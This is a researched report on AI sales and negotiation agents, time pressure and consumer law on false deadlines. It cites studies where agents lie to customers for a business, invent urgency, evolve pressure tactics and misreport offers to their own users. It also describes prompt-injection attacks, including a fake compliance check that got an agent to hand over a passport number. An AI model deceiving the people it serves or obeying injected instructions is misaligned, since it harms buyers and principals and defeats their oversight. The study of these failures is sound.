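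People can also use delay against software if they have the time. *Bargaining with Algorithms* (Porat, 2024) describes an experiment with an algorithm that didn't chat but set each person's price based on their past purchases. According to Jotwell, an online law journal, people held back early purchases to get better prices later, especially if the researchers had explained how the algorithm worked. Holding back signaled that they wouldn't pay much. A time-limited offer makes this tactic harder to use.

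### Does a fast AI make people impatient?

An AI might affect how people think about time even if it never mentions a deadline. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Time is shrinking in the eye of AI* that people associate AI with fast processing, and that thinking about speed makes delays feel longer. People then become less willing to wait for a larger reward.

In the first experiment in *Artificial intelligence makes consumers more impatient* (Petrova, 2026), people imagined asking for holiday advice and waited 20 seconds for a reply from either a travel specialist or a chatbot. They then chose between a $30 rebate immediately and a $35 rebate in four weeks. Those who waited for the chatbot were significantly more likely to take the $30.

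The effect disappeared when the AI replied at once instead of after 15 seconds, so an agent that answers in four seconds may not make buyers much more impatient, and a seller who wanted impatient customers might do better to add a pause. The effect also disappeared when people read that the AI was deliberately taking extra time to give good advice, and when they were given a calendar date, such as October 17, rather than "one month."

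Impatience doesn't always help the seller. When an AI picked car loans, people preferred shorter loans with higher monthly payments. That preference would push the car buyer from the first example towards the five-year loan, which is cheaper. Real borrowers on LendingTree, a site that uses an algorithm to select loans, also chose shorter loans than the industry average, although they may differ from other borrowers in many ways.

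The effect would be more useful to a seller offering a small discount now instead of a better price next month. But the AI in these experiments was an adviser, the choices involved delays of weeks or months, and nobody was haggling. The results don't show that bargaining with a bot makes buyers concede sooner.

*Choose Your Agent* (2026) comes closer to testing reply speed, though its AI was helping the person. People played a bargaining game in which they could consult AI advisers and coaches. The researchers rejected one model because it took more than 40 seconds to answer and chose another that averaged about 10.5 seconds. They report that waiting for replies under a time limit led people to make their own quick moves rather than follow the AI's advice. A buyer might likewise give up on a slow adviser when a seller's agent is sending offers every few seconds.

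### Soft agents and tough ones

How hard an AI agent bargains depends heavily on how it was built. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people, two language models from 2024 and a purpose-built statistical program in a game where groups of three traded coloured chips that each player valued differently. Each group contained only people or only one kind of software, so the study shows how each bargains with its own kind but not how they bargain with each other.

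In the middle version of the game, people captured 59% of the possible gains and GPT-4o captured 62%. People proposed trading roughly equal numbers of chips, while GPT-4o often offered more chips than it asked for. The statistical program asked for more than it offered and was often refused, but it still captured 74% to 80% of the gains across the three versions.

The program did this by learning from every answer. Each player valued a blue chip at somewhere between $0.10 and $1.00, and everyone valued a green chip at $0.50. If another player refused to give a green chip for a blue one, the program treated blue as worth less than $0.50 to that player and adjusted its next proposal.

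A seller's agent could use the same method, which would give it a reason to make many offers even to a buyer who reads them all carefully. Each refusal would narrow its estimate of what she is willing to pay. She could mislead it by refusing offers she would otherwise accept, but she might lose a good deal. A sale also ends once she accepts, so the agent gets fewer chances to learn than in a game with repeated trades.

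In the third study of *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Mell, Lucas and colleagues, 2020), 190 people had ten minutes to divide 20 items with an agent that they thought represented another participant. The agents followed fixed rules rather than using a language model. Tough agents opened by demanding nearly everything and conceded slowly, while fair ones proposed balanced splits. Half of each kind were polite and half were rude.

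| | Tough agents | Fair agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Points for the agent | 36.6 | 32.0 |
| Points for the person | 24.7 | 30.0 |
| Support for deceptive tactics, before | 4.10 | 4.30 |
| Support for deceptive tactics, after | 4.32 | 3.99 |

The tough agents earned about 14% more, almost entirely at the person's expense. Rudeness didn't affect either side's points, so a buyer can't tell from an agent's friendly tone whether she is getting a good deal.

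The researchers also asked people how willing they would be to have their own agent lie, withhold information or manipulate emotions. Willingness rose a little after people bargained with a tough agent and fell after they bargained with a fair one. The fall was statistically reliable, and so was the difference between the two changes, but the rise alone was not. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that fair agents reduce people's willingness to deceive than that tough agents increase it.

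All four agents had the same ten-minute limit. If they had no deal near the end, they made a last offer that slightly favoured the person, so the experiment doesn't test an agent that holds out until the deadline.

### Do AI sales agents invent urgency?

Developers gave an agent on Xianyu the option of creating urgency. It is less clear whether an agent would make up a deadline or shortage if nobody suggested it.

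The largest field evidence comes from *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), which reports a trial on 100 shopping, travel and service websites. The trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to different versions of each site. Some saw Javo, a sales agent made by Tannenbaum's company, and others saw an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The instructions for both agents banned false urgency, false scarcity and invented reviews, and a filter checked for them.

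Auditors found banned pressure tactics in 0.01% of Javo's messages and 0.05% of the other agent's. They reviewed about 2,000 conversations for each agent, most of them short, so these figures probably represent only a handful of messages. Javo still raised revenue per visitor by 10% compared with having no agent, and return and cancellation rates didn't rise. Although the company had an interest in a good result, the trial is evidence that an agent can sell well without lying about deadlines. It doesn't show what either agent would do without the ban.

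Agents sometimes lie to benefit whoever they represent, even when not told to. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents with simulated customers. Each model first had to show that it knew what the customer was owed, such as a refund to her card. It then received a private business reason to withhold what she was owed.

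With only that incentive, the models made false claims in about a quarter of cases on average. When the researchers told them to deceive, the figure rose to about 69%. Rates varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 never lied in the scored cases, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of them without being told to. A firm's choice of model could therefore matter as much as its instructions to the model.

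The benchmark doesn't report how often the models invented deadlines, and its check of the models' knowledge covered only what the customer was owed. A model that lies about a refund might also lie about stock, but that has to be measured separately.

AI agents given selling goals have pressured other AI agents to decide quickly. *EvoEmo* (2025) describes a method for improving the emotional tactics of AI sellers by selecting those that earned the most from AI buyers. The sellers began to threaten a price rise unless the buyer committed within five rounds, and to offer good prices only to buyers who decided immediately. Some also made false claims about demand. The selection process produced these tactics without anyone having to choose them. It is unknown whether these tactics work as well on people.

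Asking for more sales may be enough to produce other kinds of manipulation. *Deception at Scale* (2025) cites an experiment by Krauß and others, who asked GPT-4 to build web pages that would increase purchases or newsletter sign-ups. Every page contained at least one "dark pattern", a design that steers people towards choices they might not otherwise make, and GPT-4 didn't warn about any of them. GPT-4 is an old model and a web page isn't a negotiation, but the request was one a shop owner might type.

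### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have separately varied an AI agent's reply speed, deadlines and number of offers while people bargained with it. The political debates described earlier limited an AI's speed and message length together, and they didn't involve a purchase. No study seems to have directly tested how often AI sales agents invent urgency when talking to people, with or without an instruction to maximise sales.

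Researchers could settle much of this with one shopping experiment. They would give each participant some money and a private list showing the cash value to them of each feature of a phone plan. An AI agent would offer them plans, some of which look cheap but cost more in total. Other shops would have better plans that take a few minutes to find. Because the researchers set the values, they would know which plans each person should refuse.

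The researchers would then randomly vary three things:

- **Reply speed.** The agent answers in four seconds or after a minute.
- **Deadline.** Its offers lapse after ten minutes or after a day.
- **Number of offers.** It makes one offer or keeps sending revised versions.

The experiment would have eight groups, all with the same underlying prices, so the agent couldn't do better just by charging less or more. If 30% of people accept a bad plan when they have a day and 40% do when they have ten minutes, about 700 participants, with half facing each deadline, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing whether the shorter deadline increases acceptance of bad plans by ten percentage points more when replies are fast would take about four times as many participants.

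The next day, everyone would choose again from all the plans, with no plan preselected and no time limit. If hurried buyers switched plans much more often than the others, the hurry probably caused some of their first purchases. Letting half the participants see other shops' plans beside the agent's offer would also show whether a deadline works by confusing people or by stopping them from looking elsewhere.

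The test for false urgency could use the same shop. The agent's records would state that the price is good for 30 days, that stock is plentiful and that no other buyer is waiting, so any claim to the contrary would be false. Before each conversation, researchers would ask the model a neutral question to check that it had understood the records. One group of agents would be told only to answer questions, and a second to sell as much as possible. A third group would also be told to sell as much as possible, but would adjust its tactics based on what had sold before.

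If an agent invents urgency in one conversation in a hundred, testing 300 conversations would give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. Comparing how often it does this under different instructions would take many more conversations, but software can search the transcripts with little effort, and people need to check only the doubtful ones.

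## Does it help to have an AI agent of one's own?

If a seller's agent can outpace a person, the buyer could use an agent too. It can read an 1,800-word offer in seconds, doesn't get flustered, and can ask every dealer in the city for a price at the same time. In tests, though, such agents have missed deadlines, accepted the first offer they received, and told the seller how much the buyer would pay. In nearly all of these tests, AI agents bargained with each other or with scripted opponents, usually on behalf of invented people.

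### What a buyer's agent could do

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that agents could make it much cheaper to search, communicate and draw up contracts. For the battery buyer, cheaper search would make a time limit far less costly. She accepted the first shop's offer of $76 because it would have lapsed while she went to the second. An agent could check the second shop's price while the first offer was still open. If the check costs nothing and both shops deliver, she pays whichever price is lower, on average 76 − 6.76 = $69.24. If the agent asks ten shops at once, and each price is equally likely to be anything from $50 to $100, the lowest will average

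50 + 50/11 ≈ $54.55

She still has a deadline, but now she can look around and meet it too. A flood of information should also matter less, since an agent could compare thirty versions of a car loan and report which one costs least in total.

Shahidi and colleagues call it an empirical question whether all this leaves people better off, and they also expect congestion and prices that are harder to compare. An example of congestion is a dealer who gets a thousand automated enquiries a day and may stop answering most of them.

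### Agents without a clock

An agent that is unaffected by time pressure can also fail to speed up when it should. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of AI agents play a hiring manager and a job candidate. The agents bargained over terms such as salary, signing bonus and start date, and each had a private table showing what every term was worth to it. They had four, five or six minutes, and each message used as much time as it would take to say aloud at 150 words a minute. The agents were given this rule but no clock.

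Two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model then behind ChatGPT, reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4%) when the researchers told them only the total time, at the start. When every message came with a note of the time left, they reached a deal in 97 of 300 (32%). They did far better when the researchers limited the number of messages instead of the time, reaching a deal in 99% of negotiations with only five messages between them.

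So the agents could bargain within tight limits. Those that knew only the total time exchanged 6.7 messages on average, more than the five that were enough when agents could count messages. Their offers were also worth about as much to the two sides as those of the agents with a countdown, but the agents without one didn't accept them before time ran out.

Other models varied widely.

| Model | Deals when told only the total time | Deals when told the time left |
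| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 45% | 72% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 31% | 32% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12% | 27% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0% | 4% |

Sehgal and colleagues suspect that Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed mainly because it bargained poorly in this game, not because it lost track of time. Qwen3-8B did much worse with reasoning turned on. It produced about 2,500 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning before each message, which left time for very few messages, and it closed no deals without the countdown.

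A principal's agent may therefore still be holding out for another $50 off when a good offer expires. Suppose the car buyer's agent has an offer that is $600 better for her than the next-best car, and the dealer really will withdraw it at noon. If the agent acts as though it has ten minutes left when it has one, she loses the $600 and the dealer loses a sale.

Ordinary software could reduce this risk by writing the time left at the top of every message the agent receives. Telling the agent to work out the time for itself is less dependable. That instruction raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest's success rate from 2% to 36%, higher than the countdown did, but it didn't improve GPT-5-mini's.

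The problem also depends on the pace of the conversation. When the researchers stopped deducting speaking time, agents with 30 seconds closed 1% of deals without the countdown and 84% with it. With two minutes or more, they closed nearly all deals either way. Two agents exchanging text under a five-minute limit would therefore probably finish in time. An agent is more likely to run out of time on a telephone call or when it has to wait for a person. The models tested all date from 2025, and newer ones may keep better track of time.

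An agent that ignores all deadlines won't be rushed by false ones, but it may lose offers that really do expire. In the $76 battery example, suppose nobody can check the second shop without leaving the first. Leaving saves the buyer $4.76 on average if the offer is still open when she returns, and costs her $1 if it isn't. She should therefore leave unless she thinks the deadline is more than about 83% likely to be real (4.76/5.76). An agent with records of how the shop treated earlier customers could estimate that likelihood much better than she could.

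### Sales pressure and forged instructions

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested whether false urgency works on agents. In the test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, an AI agent negotiates for a simulated principal over matters like refunds, medical bills and the sale of a bicycle. The principal sets a limit, says which offers the agent may accept without asking, and sometimes forbids it to mention a particular fact. The opponent follows a script, so Liu could replay the same situation with different tactics and measure the effect of each.

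In the urgency version, the opponent claimed that its offer was about to expire, although its offers kept improving. Across 17 models, the share of negotiations in which the agent breached a duty to its principal rose by one percentage point, a change small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.25). The share rose by 16 points when the opponent's message contained a hidden instruction, a trick known as prompt injection. One such message was disguised as an automated compliance check that required the customer's passport number and home address, and the agent supplied both.

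A dishonest dealer might therefore gain more by forging an instruction to a buyer's agent than by starting a countdown. The agent fails because it obeys the wrong party, so more time to think might not help.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in a simulated market where customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents, though none of the tactics it tested was a deadline. The stronger models mostly resisted fake awards, invented reviews and scare stories about competitors. Several weaker models fell for some of these, and they often sent every payment to the business that used injected instructions.

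Urgency may still affect agents. In Sehgal and colleagues' experiment, adding "Deadline approaching-act with urgency" to every message led GPT-5.1-chat-latest to close even more deals than the countdown did. The researchers added this reminder, and accepting sooner was probably right because the agents kept running out of time. But a model that speeds up when researchers tell it to might also do so when a seller tells it to.

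Liu's measure could miss an agent that hurried into a poor deal it was authorised to accept, because the agent would not have breached any duty. Liu also tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and none of the largest.

Depending on the model, the agents also told the opponent their principal's limit in between 2% and 80% of negotiations. The scripted opponent then offered exactly that amount and conceded nothing more. Liu measured the effect with a simple rule-based agent that normally captured 70% of the gain available to its principal. After Liu added one sentence revealing the limit, the agent captured nothing. Real opponents may be less ruthless, and Liu notes that today's AI negotiators often fail to use a limit they have learned.

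Some agents also revealed that their principal had a deadline, lacked alternatives or was eager to settle. Liu scripted the opponent to penalize this too, by giving up at most half of the available gain. The penalty is therefore not a finding, and it contrasts with Moore's evidence that people can benefit from revealing a final deadline.

False claims that an offer was final did more damage than false urgency. Whenever a simulated company said that its offer was final and that nobody could review it, somebody actually could. The agents asked for a review only 56% of the time.

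In all, 48% of the agreements breached at least one duty. The best model succeeded in 75% of negotiations, compared with 92% for the fixed rules, which Liu wrote knowing how the test worked. A buyer can't tell from a signed deal that her agent represented her well.

### The first offer to arrive

In Bansal and colleagues' market, customers' agents looked for restaurants or building contractors that offered everything the customer wanted, and the businesses' agents replied with proposals. The customers' agents chose the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever chose the third. In some settings, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the first. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage, and conclude that speed mattered more than quality.

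This first-proposal bias could cancel the benefit of an agent's search. If the agent asks ten battery shops and takes the first offer, the buyer pays $75 on average instead of about $55 for the cheapest offer, assuming that quick shops are no cheaper than slow ones. A seller whose agent answers in one second wouldn't need to set a deadline, because the buyer's agent wouldn't wait for other offers.

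However, the result doesn't show that agents turned down better offers. The paper doesn't describe the later proposals as better than the first, and the three businesses were identical in a related test of whether agents favoured businesses at the top of a list. When offers are identical, taking the first is sensible because waiting gains nothing.

A separate experiment gives clearer evidence that agents compare sellers badly. When the researchers increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to reason as little as possible) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted them all, but contacting more businesses didn't lead to better results.

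Bansal and colleagues suspect that an agent given a long list of options contacts more unsuitable businesses, gets poor proposals early and accepts one. Long lists do people almost no harm on average, so too much choice may affect these agents more than the buyers they were meant to help.

The AI agents did much better with a good shortlist. When the researchers gave them the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may compare offers more patiently. A buyer doesn't have to rely on that, because a simple program could collect replies for ten minutes and then pass them to her agent together, in random order.

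### When one side has the better agent

A buyer's agent may also be weaker than the one it faces. Anthropic ran four simultaneous copies of Project Deal, the market for employees' belongings described earlier. In the copy that counted, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In two of the other copies, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

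An Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying it. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

The employees didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the Opus agents' deals 4.05 on average and the Haiku agents' deals 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 11 of them preferred what Haiku had got them. Some may have liked that set of items better. But if people can't spot a bad result when they see both sets, they are unlikely to spot one when they see only one set.

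Telling agents to bargain aggressively didn't help much either. They didn't sell significantly more or get significantly better prices, once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had chosen.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a follow-up in which employees in six offices traded books through agents. The company re-ran the markets with different models and instructions, and again found that the model mattered more than the instructions. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times story, adds that agents told to be tough did slightly better. Some cooperative agents accepted a book their principal liked less so that everyone would get one. A car buyer might not want her agent to make a similar concession to the dealer.

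The book market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their principals. Each agent learned a person's tastes in a chat of about five minutes. When the agent and the person ranked the same ten books, they agreed on the order of 61% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat. In Project Deal, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

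A car buyer could brief her agent just as poorly. In five minutes she can tell it that she wants a used car for under $30,000, but she probably can't work out how much more she would pay for a large boot.

Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School has run more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, including ones over leases and employment contracts. According to 凤凰网, she thinks good agents could give skilled representation to people who never had the time to learn to negotiate or the money to hire someone. Agents could also widen the gap if the people with the most resources use the strongest ones. In one of her negotiations, an agent tried to extract private information from its opponent through prompt injection, so a weak agent may be vulnerable to manipulation as well as hard bargaining.

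I expect the gap to favour dealers over car buyers. A dealer can spread the cost of testing and improving an agent over hundreds of sales, while most people buy a car only every few years and would learn little from one purchase about how good their agent was.

### The person who still has to say yes

How much time an agent saves depends on how much it leaves to its principal. An adviser suggests what to say next, a coach comments on what she plans to say, and a delegate negotiates for her. With an adviser or a coach, she still has to answer the seller before the deadline, and she also has to read the advice. In the bargaining game described earlier, people short of time made their own quick moves instead of waiting for advice. A delegate can do the reading and haggling, but the principal may still have to approve the deal.

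*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents that had only a written description of a user's preferences with agents that could talk to the user, across 11,200 runs of seven bargaining games. Another AI model played the user, who could give instructions, answer questions and refuse the final deal.

| What the user did | Change in the user's payout | Negotiations in which the agent misbehaved towards the user |
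| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave only passive replies, such as "I'll leave it to you" | −0.3% | 8.6% |
| Talked to the agent at the start, then gave passive replies | +7.0% | 8.8% |
| Took part throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% |

A conversation at the start gave about half the benefit of taking part throughout, which is useful for someone who can't watch her phone all day. The benefit was 36% in a simple game of haggling over one item, but only 1.4% in a game about a used car.

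The misbehaviour was mostly misreporting. One agent told its user that the other side had offered $52 when it had offered $48. In 2.5% of negotiations, the agent put false time pressure on its own user. One agent said it would finalise the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit.

Agents with a user also put more false pressure on the other side. Without being told to, they invented urgency in 0.9% of negotiations, compared with 0.2% for agents without a user. One threatened to turn to other buyers who didn't exist. They also presented a user's flexible wishes as fixed demands in 17% of negotiations, up from 3%. None of this was linked to better deals.

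Some models behaved far better than others. GPT-5.6 Terra misbehaved towards its user in 1.6% of negotiations, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in half. A real person might catch some of this misbehavior, or might trust the agent more than the simulated user did.

The simulated users couldn't see what the agents wrote to each other. A real buyer might be able to read those messages, but checking them takes the time her agent was supposed to save. Suppose her agent condenses the dealer's 1,800-word offer into 100 words and asks her to approve it within two minutes. She can read the summary in 25 seconds, but the full offer would take her seven and a half minutes. If the summary mentions the lower monthly payment but leaves out the extra year on the loan, she may approve the same bad deal that the dealer's agent could have rushed her into.

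Requests for approval also pile up when several agents work for one person. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that 80% of the delays in the company's Claude sessions came from agents waiting for people. Both findings come from ordinary office work, where no seller was trying to exploit the backlog.

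A seller could easily set a deadline that gives a buyer's agent enough time to respond but not enough to consult the buyer. For example, a dealer's agent might give the buyer's agent 60 seconds to accept an offer while the buyer is in a meeting. Her agent would have to let the offer go or accept it without asking her. In Liu's benchmark, agents accepted an offer or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2% to 23% of negotiations, depending on the model.

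She could instead authorise the agent in advance to accept any deal below a certain total cost, so that it could meet a 60-second deadline without consulting her. But she would need enough time beforehand to choose the figure well, and the agent would have to keep it secret. The agent would also have to adjust if she changed her mind. When Liu's simulated principal tightened its limit partway through, 13% of the agreements reached afterwards met the old limit but not the new one.

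## Which pressure tactics are illegal?

A business that lies to a consumer about a deadline breaks the law in the European Union, Britain and the United States, whether a salesperson or an AI agent tells the lie. The law is much less clear about deadlines that are real but very short, and it sets almost no limit on how fast or how much a seller may write. Most of these rules predate AI sales agents and come from dealings with human sellers or ordinary websites, so how they apply to agents is partly inference.

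### False deadlines

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) has a blacklist of practices that are illegal in all circumstances. Point 7 bans falsely stating that a product, or particular terms, will be available only for a very limited time. The ban applies when the seller makes the claim to get an immediate decision and "deprive consumers of sufficient opportunity or time to make an informed choice".

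A dealer whose agent gives a buyer a false five-minute deadline breaks point 7 even if she would still have bought the car with more time to think. Point 7 doesn't apply if the dealer really does withdraw the price after five minutes.

An invented rival buyer usually falls under the directive's general ban on misleading actions. A regulator then has to show that the lie was likely to make an average consumer take a decision she would not otherwise have taken. This is easier to show because the EU's Court of Justice held in *Trento Sviluppo* (2013) that entering a shop counts as such a decision. Staying in a chat to avoid losing the car might count too.

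Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has a similar blacklist, which also covers false time limits. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can now decide without going to court that a firm has broken these rules. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, according to the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026).

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" practices in general, without a blacklist of specific ones. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choice. A false deadline easily meets that test. In its guides on deceptive pricing, the FTC tells sellers not to call an offer limited when it isn't. Its staff report *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light* (2022) lists countdown clocks that reset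 when they run out as a dark pattern.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive anyone. But it generally can't fine a firm for a first breach of section 5, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it harder for the agency to get customers' money back. Buyers can't sue under section 5, so they have to rely on state consumer laws.

The European and British rules apply to businesses. The Xianyu agent described earlier haggles for individuals, and a person selling an old bicycle isn't normally a trader under EU law. If a company offered a similar agent in Europe, the blacklist might not cover a seller whose agent sent "the price may soon rise" messages, though the company would still be a business.

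### Catching a false timer

A false countdown on a website is easy to test. An investigator can reload the page and see whether the clock restarts, or wait until it reaches zero and check whether the offer is still available.

For *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Mathur, Acar and colleagues used software to collect about 53,000 product pages from roughly 11,000 shopping websites. They found 393 countdown timers on 361 sites. Of these, 157 timers on 140 sites were deceptive, because the timer restarted with the same offer or the offer was still available after the timer ran out. They also found 22 companies that supplied shops with ready-made dark patterns.

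Consumer authorities from 23 EU countries, Norway and Iceland checked 399 online shops and found false timers on 42 of them, the European Commission reported in January 2023. That is about 11%, compared with just over 1% of all the sites in Mathur and colleagues' crawl. Much of the gap is probably due to method. The crawler saw only some of each site's pages, while the authorities picked the shops and knew what to look for. Neither figure is a good guide to how common false timers are now.

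An AI agent's false deadline would be harder to find, because the agent can mention it to one customer and not the next, and there may be no countdown clock to check by reloading the page. An inspector could pose as a buyer, let the deadline pass and ask for the same price again, but would have to do this many times to catch an agent that lies only occasionally. However, chats leave transcripts, and a regulator that can demand them from the dealer has far better evidence than it would have of what a salesman said in person.

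### What regulators have done about it

The clearest example of a penalty for false timers is from 2024, when the Dutch consumer authority fined Epic Games €1.125 million over the item shop in its game Fortnite. Players could still buy some items after the countdown ended. Part of the fine was for the timers, and the rest was for messages that pressed children to buy.

New York's attorney general reached a $2.6 million settlement in 2022 with Fareportal, which runs travel sites such as CheapOair. The company's software warned customers that only a few tickets were left, but it calculated that number by adding one to the number of tickets they had searched for. It used a random number generator for the number of people supposedly looking at the same flight. The Xianyu agent's urgency messages are random in much the same way.

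British cases have so far mostly ended with companies promising to change. The discount site Wowcher agreed in 2024 to change its countdown timers and its claims about popular deals. It also gave customers more than £4 million in credit, but that was for signing them up to a paid membership. In November 2025, the CMA opened an investigation under the new Act into whether the furniture retailer Wayfair's time-limited sales ended when it said they would. EU authorities told the clothing retailer Shein in May 2025 that its false purchase deadlines and other practices broke the law.

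All of these cases concern websites or a game. They matter for AI agents because they show that regulators will act on a false deadline produced by software. But nobody had to decide what a chatbot's words meant or whether the party it acted for knew what it had said.

### Asking again and again

The EU blacklist also bans "persistent and unwanted solicitations" by telephone, email or other remote media. No fixed number of messages makes a seller persistent. In *StWL Städtische Werke Lauf* (2021), a case about advertisements placed in people's email inboxes, the Court of Justice considered whether the advertisements were frequent and regular enough to count as persistent, and whether the recipient had agreed to receive them.

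The car buyer opened the chat herself, so she wanted at least some messages, but she asked about the warranty, not for thirty versions of the deal. If she tells the agent to stop and it then emails her every day for a week, the dealer faces much greater legal risk.

Pressure that isn't on the blacklist can still be an illegal "aggressive practice" if it involves harassment, coercion or undue influence. It must also significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice, or be likely to, and be likely to lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits someone's ability to make an informed decision. Courts consider the timing and persistence of the pressure, and whether the seller knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the buyer's judgement.

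The most useful case on time to think is *Orange Polska* (2019), in which customers ordered a telephone contract and then had to sign it while a courier waited at the door. The Court of Justice held that this wasn't aggressive in itself, even if customers couldn't read all the terms while the courier was there. But it could become aggressive if, for example, the seller said that anyone who delayed signing would get worse terms later. The Court didn't limit that example to false statements, so a real deadline might qualify if it put enough pressure on the customer.

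Suppose a buyer tells a car dealer's AI agent that her car has broken down, that she'll lose her job if she misses Monday's shift, and that she hasn't slept. If the agent then shortens the deadline, she could argue that the dealer knowingly exploited her situation, since everything she told the agent is in the dealer's records. The dealer would reply that no employee had read it, and courts haven't settled whether that matters.

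American law is strictest about telephone calls. The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule bars sellers from calling people repeatedly to annoy, abuse or harass them. Sellers may call only between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m., and they must stop calling anyone who asks them to. Penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation.

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (1991) generally requires consent before a business calls a mobile phone with an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that this includes AI-generated voices. A dealer using "Pam", the AI voice that offers car owners discounts on servicing, therefore generally needs their consent to call their mobiles. Someone called unlawfully can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 per call if the caller broke the law wilfully.

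The Supreme Court ruled in June 2025 that courts don't have to follow the Commission's reading of the Act. A court could find that the Act doesn't cover AI voices, but that seems very unlikely because the Act refers to "artificial" voices. These rules on calls don't apply to a chat on the dealer's website.

### Can the buyer undo the deal?

Fines don't release the car buyer from her loan. EU countries must give consumers harmed by unfair practices a remedy, such as compensation, a lower price or an end to the contract. In the United States, she might rely on undue influence, an older contract-law doctrine that lets a person cancel an agreement if someone overpowered their judgement.

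The leading case on rushing someone into a decision is *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District*, which a California appeals court decided in 1966. Police had arrested Donald Odorizzi, a schoolteacher, on charges of homosexual activity, which was then a crime. After he had been questioned, booked and released on bail, and had not slept for about forty hours, his superintendent and principal came to his flat. They told him to resign immediately and said there was no time to consult a lawyer. They also said that if he refused, the district would dismiss him and publicise the case. He resigned, and the charges were later dropped.

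The court let him try to cancel his resignation. It looked for both a person who was unusually easy to influence at the time and excessive pressure from the other side, and it listed seven signs of such pressure.

| Sign of excessive pressure | In the car buyer's chat |
| --- | --- |
| Discussion at an unusual or inappropriate time | No, she opened the chat on her lunch break |
| Signing in an unusual place | No |
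| Insistent demands to finish at once | Yes, the price lapses in five minutes |
| Extreme emphasis on the consequences of delay | Weak, since she loses only the price |
| Several persuaders against one person | Doubtful, since one agent sends all the messages |
| No adviser on the weaker side | Yes, she is alone |
| Statements that there is no time for advice | Not in words, though five minutes has much the same effect |

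A court needn't find all seven, but several should be present together. Two are clearly present in the buyer's case, and perhaps a third. She would probably lose anyway, because an ordinary customer on her lunch break isn't unusually easy to influence, and she can close the window. The judges warned against using the doctrine to escape a bad bargain. For example, a woman who buys a dress on impulse and regrets it after a friend has seen it can't return it merely because the saleswoman used all her wiles.

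The case is stronger if she has just been bereaved, the agent contacts her at midnight, and it tells her there is no time to ring the bank. It is unclear whether thirty messages from one agent could count as "several persuaders". That sign seems to concern a lone person being outnumbered, and software that answers every objection within four seconds might have a similar effect.

If the deadline was false, she has a simpler argument. American contract law generally lets a person cancel a deal if a fraudulent or important false statement led her to make it and she was justified in relying on that statement. She doesn't have to show that she was exhausted or frightened, but she does have to show that the false deadline helped bring about the sale. Few people would go to court over $1,450, though.

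### Who answers for the agent?

The firm that uses an AI agent is usually responsible for what the agent does. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tells businesses that they are as responsible for an agent's actions as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. It wants firms to test their agents before using them, have people check the agents' work regularly, and fix problems quickly, especially when an agent deals with many customers. Offers and price reductions must be genuine. The guidance, as published in March, doesn't mention sales deadlines or how fast an agent replies.

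In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay a customer about C$800 because its chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but few seem likely to accept the airline's argument.

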